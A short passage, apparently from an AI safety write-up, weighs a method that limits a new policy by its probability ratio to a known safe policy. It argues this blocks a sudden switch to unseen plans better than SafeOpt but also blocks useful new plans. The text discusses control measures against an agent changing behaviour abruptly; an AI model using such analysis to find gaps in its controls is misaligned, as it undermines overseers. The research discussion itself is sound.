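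This method would handle a sudden switch better than SafeOpt does. If the new policy switches to a plan that the safe policy never uses, the ratio is infinite and the limit excludes the plan. But the limit excludes useful new plans for the same reason. If the safe policy is an agent under a penalty so heavy that it has only ever done nothing, the new agent would have to do nothing too.
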